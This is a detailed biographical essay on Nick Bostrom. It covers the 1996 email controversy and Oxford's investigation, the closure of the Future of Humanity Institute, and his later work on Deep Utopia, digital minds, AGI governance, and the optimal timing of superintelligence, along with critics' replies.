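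Bostrom disowned the whole email, since his statement that it misrepresented his views covers the claim about intelligence as well as the slur. But he never said that the claim was false, and he declined to answer the genetic question. The critics were therefore right that he left something open, though it is narrower than what he asserted in 1996.

He also discussed eugenics, which the email does not appear to mention. He wrote that he does not support it "as the term is commonly understood", and that some of the worst atrocities of the twentieth century had been committed in its name. He added that some bioethicists use the word much more broadly, to include genetic screening of embryos in fertility treatment, for instance, and that he favours wide parental choice in such matters, including some uses that go beyond treating disease. He then listed several of his publications on enhancement.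 Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics was a motive behind longtermism. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (2023) recalled that Bostrom had once listed "dysgenic pressures" among existential threats, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children and so lower the intelligence of the species. He had added that this might never happen, because the trend might not last or parents might be able to use genetic engineering. Parental choice differs greatly from the coercive programmes that most people associate with eugenics, but by defending it in an apology for a racist email he invited readers to connect the two.

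Oxford responded within days. A spokesperson said the university and the Faculty were investigating, and condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. On 13 January the Faculty Board wrote that it does not moderate its members' opinions but has no room for hate speech. It rejected the language of the email and the views that had "come to light" in both the email and the apology, so the Board seems to have considered the apology part of the problem at that stage. A Black classics student who also studied philosophy told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

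The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff asked the university what would happen to the institute. According to Ough, the university refused to discuss this with them, saying it was a matter for the director.

The investigation ended on 10 August 2023, and Bostrom returned to his duties. He has published an extract from the outcome, in which the university told him, "we do not consider you to be a racist". It also said that it did not consider him to hold racist views and that it considered his January apology sincere, and it commended him for acknowledging the distress he had caused. The extract does not mention the claim about IQ.

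### Closure

Senior staff had been looking for a way to save the institute throughout these years. They considered keeping Bostrom as head of research and appointing a chief executive to manage everything else. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university altogether. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford, and none of the plans succeeded. Some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, though Ough reports no evidence for this.

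In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 Hammond heard from a university IT worker that FHI was closing. The worker had come to tell him that he would have to hand back his computer. Sandberg published his final report on 12 April, according to the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* (2024), and the institute closed four days later. Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a book. He told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out".

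The university gave no reason in its public statement. A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* (2024) called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for "an important contribution to the study of the future of humanity". According to Bostrom, the university told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

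### Why it closed

Sandberg attributes FHI's decline to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The institute wanted to move fast and hire people from many fields, while the Faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. Bostrom described to Ough a culture in which a Faculty replaces a teacher of ancient philosophy with another one after forty years. The 308 emails and the lost forecasting grant support this account. But the Global Priorities Institute, another young research group in the same Faculty with similar interests, was still running when FHI closed, so the Faculty's rules alone were not enough to close an institute of this kind, at least by 2024. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric than FHI and its work as easier for other academics to recognise as scholarship.

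Sandberg concedes that FHI shared the blame because it did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. Its members several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because they misjudged how people would take a message. He also thinks the institute partly failed to reorganise and delegate as it grew.

Other former staff are harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator who left for Cambridge, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He had left well before Timpson became chair, so the trouble cannot all date from 2018, when several staff say relations worsened. Many of the offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the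 Faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs that things were going wrong. She thought his stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute that had to deal with politics. She also thought much of FHI's research was poor.

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, saw a conflict between the Faculty, which valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, and FHI, which valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". As FHI attracted donors who attached fewer conditions to their money, it had less reason to produce what the Faculty wanted. An academic from another department had the impression that Oxford's philosophers did not think much of the institute. Another academic, with links to the Faculty, found it either amusing or terrifying that paperwork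 had closed a group set up to study threats to humanity.

The email surfaced more than two years after the freeze began, so it cannot explain the freeze or the departures of 2021 and 2022. In 2019, before the freeze, FHI's staff had compiled a list of threats to the institute's existence. Many of the entries were administrative obstacles, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. The email could have influenced the decision of late 2023, which came only months after the inquiry ended. Bostrom says that he asked the university about this and that it denied any connection, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Even if the denial is accurate, the affair hurt FHI, because the suspension removed its director while his colleagues were trying to save the institute.

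The Bankman-Fried scandal came too late to explain the hiring freeze. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group hostile to FHI's ideas, speculated in its commentary *End of the Future of Humanity* (2024) that the scandal might have affected Oxford's attitude. Torres, who has called FHI's outlook a "noxious ideology", opposed the research itself. There is little sign that Oxford did, since it praised FHI's contribution and said that others at the university would probably continue the work.

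The reason Bostrom says the university gave him fits the dates better, because the shortage of administrators had already slowed hiring before the freeze. That reason leaves open whether the Faculty was unable to manage FHI or no longer wanted to. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with entirely different staff, for what it called "big-picture thinking" about AI. The new lab may need far less administration than FHI did, but the announcement makes it harder to believe that a lack of administrators was the only obstacle.

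## Work and public positions since leaving Oxford, 2024 to 2026

Bostrom's next organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, became a British company in August 2023, eight months before FHI closed. The Companies House entry *MACROSTRATEGY RESEARCH INITIATIVE LIMITED* lists one director, Tobias Newberry, who took office on 7 August, three days before Oxford ended its investigation of Bostrom. Someone was therefore probably preparing for work outside the university while senior staff were still trying to save FHI.

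The register gives Newberry's occupation as chief of staff and does not list Bostrom as an officer. Bostrom's 2025 CV lists him as founder and principal researcher from 2024, while *Media resources and contact information*, a page on one of his websites, lists him as founder and director of research. Neither the register's list of officers nor that page shows how many people work there or who funds it. The page also mentions a book in progress on an undisclosed topic, which may be *Deep Utopia*, since the page leaves out that title.

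Bostrom's public work from these years consists of one book and a series of papers, most of them still working papers.

### Deep Utopia

*Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* came out on 27 March 2024, three weeks before FHI closed, and won a gold medal at that year's Living Now Book Awards. Bostrom had written about how AI could go wrong in *Superintelligence*, but in this book he assumes that the machines are safe and everyone shares in the wealth, and asks what people would then do with their lives. The book takes the form of a week of lectures by a fictional Bostrom, with interruptions from students and side stories, including one about a rich man who leaves his fortune to a portable heater.

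Losing our jobs is the easier part of the problem, because people without jobs can still fill their days. But much of what we do in our free time also has a purpose. People exercise to get fit, study to learn things, and look after their children because the children need it. With advanced enough technology, a pill could provide the fitness, a direct change to the brain the knowledge, and a robot might be the better carer. There would then be little practical reason to do anything yourself, a condition Bostrom calls deep redundancy.

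Bostrom answers first that people could feel far more pleasure than they do now, a possibility he thinks philosophers are too quick to dismiss. They could also attach the pleasure to things worth appreciating, such as beauty or understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A machine could put the ball in the hole, but a golfer who wants to go round the course in few strokes cannot delegate that. Finally, some purposes depend on other people and on traditions. If you have promised a friend to do something in person, or want to honour a dead parent, a robot cannot do it for you.

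Bostrom accepts that some kinds of purpose would become rarer, especially the kind that comes from being badly needed, but he thinks such a life could still be much better than ours overall. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay mostly about Bostrom's later work, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that most readers' reaction to these scenarios will be closer to "yuck". Disgust is weak evidence about a way of life that nobody has tried. The artificial purposes are a more serious difficulty, because people who play golf today also have needs to meet, and it is hard to know whether games would satisfy people who had nothing else.

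### Digital minds and the cosmic host

If machines do all the work, it matters whether they have interests of their own. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a former FHI colleague, address this in "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society". They circulated a draft in 2022, and Bostrom's CV lists the paper as forthcoming in a Cambridge journal in 2025. The paper is a long list of short claims rather than a single argument. Bostrom and Shulman hold that what a mind is made of makes no moral difference in itself, so a digital mind with the same workings and experiences as a person would matter just as much.

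They do not claim to know whether present AI systems have moral status, but they point out that the usual training methods would be gravely wrong if used on humans, because they would alter and replace people without their consent. One inexpensive measure they propose is for developers to store enough information about their systems to restore them later, so that a wiser society could make amends if the systems turned out to have been wronged.

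Other propositions concern politics. A digital mind can be copied quickly, so a rule of one mind, one vote would let whoever could make the most copies win an election. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Bostrom and Shulman described possible minds that would get far more well-being than we do from the same resources. Anyone who wanted to maximise total well-being would then have to give them everything. Bostrom and Shulman suggested a compromise in which humans keep a small share. In a vastly richer economy, humans could live extremely well on a ten-thousandth of the total, and the digital minds would hardly notice the loss. This works only if the economy becomes that rich and if the minds, or whoever controls them, keep to the bargain.

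"AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024) is more speculative. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever powerful beings may shape the universe on the largest scale, such as alien civilisations, their superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. These beings may have settled on shared norms. If so, Bostrom argues, we have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that would be a good citizen among them, instead of one that serves only humans or imposes our values everywhere. He recommends humility, since we would be newcomers and much weaker than the others. But we have never observed the host or its norms, and anyone could claim its authority for almost any policy. Bostrom describes his views as quite tentative.

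### Open global investment

Bostrom also took up the more practical question of who should own the companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. In "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI", a 2025 working paper listed among the recent additions on Longterm Wiki's copy of his home page, he proposes that private companies build AGI under government rules and that people and institutions anywhere in the world be able to buy shares in them.

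Bostrom compares open investment with a secret state project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. Open investment can start from existing companies and laws, which is a great advantage if time is short. Foreigners who own part of a company also have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom presents the model as imperfect but better than the realistic alternatives. Its weaknesses are that people without savings cannot buy shares, and that the host government might seize such an important company.

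Bostrom thought that time might be short. In September 2025 he told the *London Standard*, "It's all happening now", and said the world seemed to be on track towards AGI (quoted in Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*).

### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

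The argument takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. Bostrom had already accepted in "Astronomical Waste" that speed becomes important on this view, and he now quantified its importance.

He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

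(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The figure of 1,400 years is an illustration, and Bostrom later said he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* led with a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years, though it called the estimate theoretical.

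We could also launch later, once safety research has reduced the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if we launched today, s the fraction by which research reduces that risk each year, and t the number of years we wait. The risk at launch is then p₀ × (1 − s)^t, and the expected number of years a person has left is

L(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400

The first part is the number of years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the value of a successful launch.

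If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, an immediate launch gives 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 expected years. The best wait in Bostrom's table is 9.4 years. By then about 21% of people alive today will have died, but the risk will have fallen to about 19%, and the expectation is about 910 years. Waiting 20 years would cut the risk to 6%, but so many people would die first that the expectation would drop to about 813 years.

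The turning point comes when the gain from another year of research no longer outweighs the deaths during that year. About 2.5% of the population dies in each year of delay. At the start, a year of research raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of a tenth, which far outweighs the deaths. When the risk is down to 19%, another year raises the chance only from about 81% to 83%, and the deaths cancel the gain.

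Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. If research is fast, the risk soon becomes small. If research achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and the model favours an immediate launch even at a 95% risk, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years and still beats 40. At 99% it favours never launching. (One entry in the table is wrong. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, and a reader who rebuilt the model found that the formula gives 31.4.)

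Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. For the same case, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay changes as follows:

| Assumptions | Best delay |
| --- | --- |
| Basic model | 9.4 years |
| People care 3% less about each later year | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years |

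Bostrom bases his practical advice on a further assumption about the pace of safety work. Researchers cannot study AGI properly before it exists, so he assumes that their progress speeds up sharply once they have the real system and later slows down. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, by 25% over the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before launch is then 1.3 years, the combined length of the two fast periods.

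If the builders can also reach AGI sooner, the best plan changes again. They could, for example, get there at once and then pause for about four years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his assumptions, the faster plan brings the launch forward by about two years but raises the risk at launch from about 15% to about 20%. The advice to hurry is therefore based on the deaths that a later launch would allow, not on greater safety.

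In a last version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and the builders test it as they go. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes four times out of five. In the five-year scenario, even these crude tests reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%, and they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years. The best approach is then a rule for responding to evidence, which Bostrom notes is useful only if the people in charge would stop after a bad result.

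### Objections and replies

Bostrom acknowledges that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, along with digital minds, simulations and the other matters he calls "arcane". Critics thought that leaving out future generations decided the result. On the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, compared the paper's stance to that of someone who does not mind killing others to avoid dying himself, and called that "deeply sociopathic". He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality.

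Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, as philosophers often do, and that he had written earlier papers on the opposite view. He wrote of the person-affecting stance, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". He also thought governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Another commenter supported him by citing a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked the question in its plainest form did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

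Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. A reader's recalculation shows how much this difference matters. It assumes that the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. The best delay in the basic model is then eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The case for haste therefore requires people to be nearly indifferent to future people, and few who hold mixed views about them would accept it.

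Jan Kulveit, the former FHI researcher, objected that existing people also want things that a count of healthy years misses, such as a world that continues after them. He predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration. Bostrom thought this plausible and said that he had no particular talent for staying "on message". People were already doing so. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark headed the summary in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". By contrast, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the abstract, which states the person-affecting assumption, in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

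Bostrom's wording added to the confusion. When a reader attacked the 97% threshold, Bostrom answered that it would be "highly misleading" to call such a risk acceptable, because the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises. But his table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". His conclusion also makes the surgery comparison without qualification, although a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed launch would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later.

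Häggström pointed out that a patient consents to surgery, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes this step. Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper. Kulveit had made a related complaint, that the model puts a social planner in the patient's place, and Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's demand for majority agreement.

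The paper does cover fairness among the living. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving them extra weight favours an earlier launch. Bostrom answers the opposing view, that 70 years is a full life, by citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

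Bostrom leaves aside who would get the new medicine, and his models assume that everyone would live longer. If only the rich received it, most people would take the risk without gaining the longer life. The models also treat death as the worst outcome, so they leave out a future in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else permanently.

Several readers asked why longer lives had to come from superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing by other means would justify a longer wait. In the five-year scenario, if death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.1 years. He thinks this is unlikely to happen quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

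### Pausing without stopping

Bostrom's concerns about a pause are mostly practical. An early pause might look pointless afterwards and discredit a later one. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into the military. If computers and algorithms kept improving during a ban, progress could be explosive when the ban ended. A world authority strong enough to enforce a ban might turn totalitarian, a fear he had already expressed in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis".

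He also describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Just as a swimmer who dreads cold water can keep putting off getting in, the people in charge might find each planned launch date a little too soon, particularly if they are always healthy and not very old, and so have time to wait.

In an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in November 2026, Bostrom took the same position. He wanted developers to be able to pause briefly for safety work, feared that restraint could become permanent, and said that his view of the risks had not changed. The timing paper is consistent with this, since its case for haste does not depend on the risk being low. The difference from *Superintelligence* is in whose interests he counts.

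The pause Bostrom likes best is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. It needs no new authority, and it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, and many of the pauses that come out best in his models last more than a year. A longer pause would need rivals to cooperate. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle.

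No arrangement for a slowdown exists. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI company employees called for the option of a slowdown and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for one.
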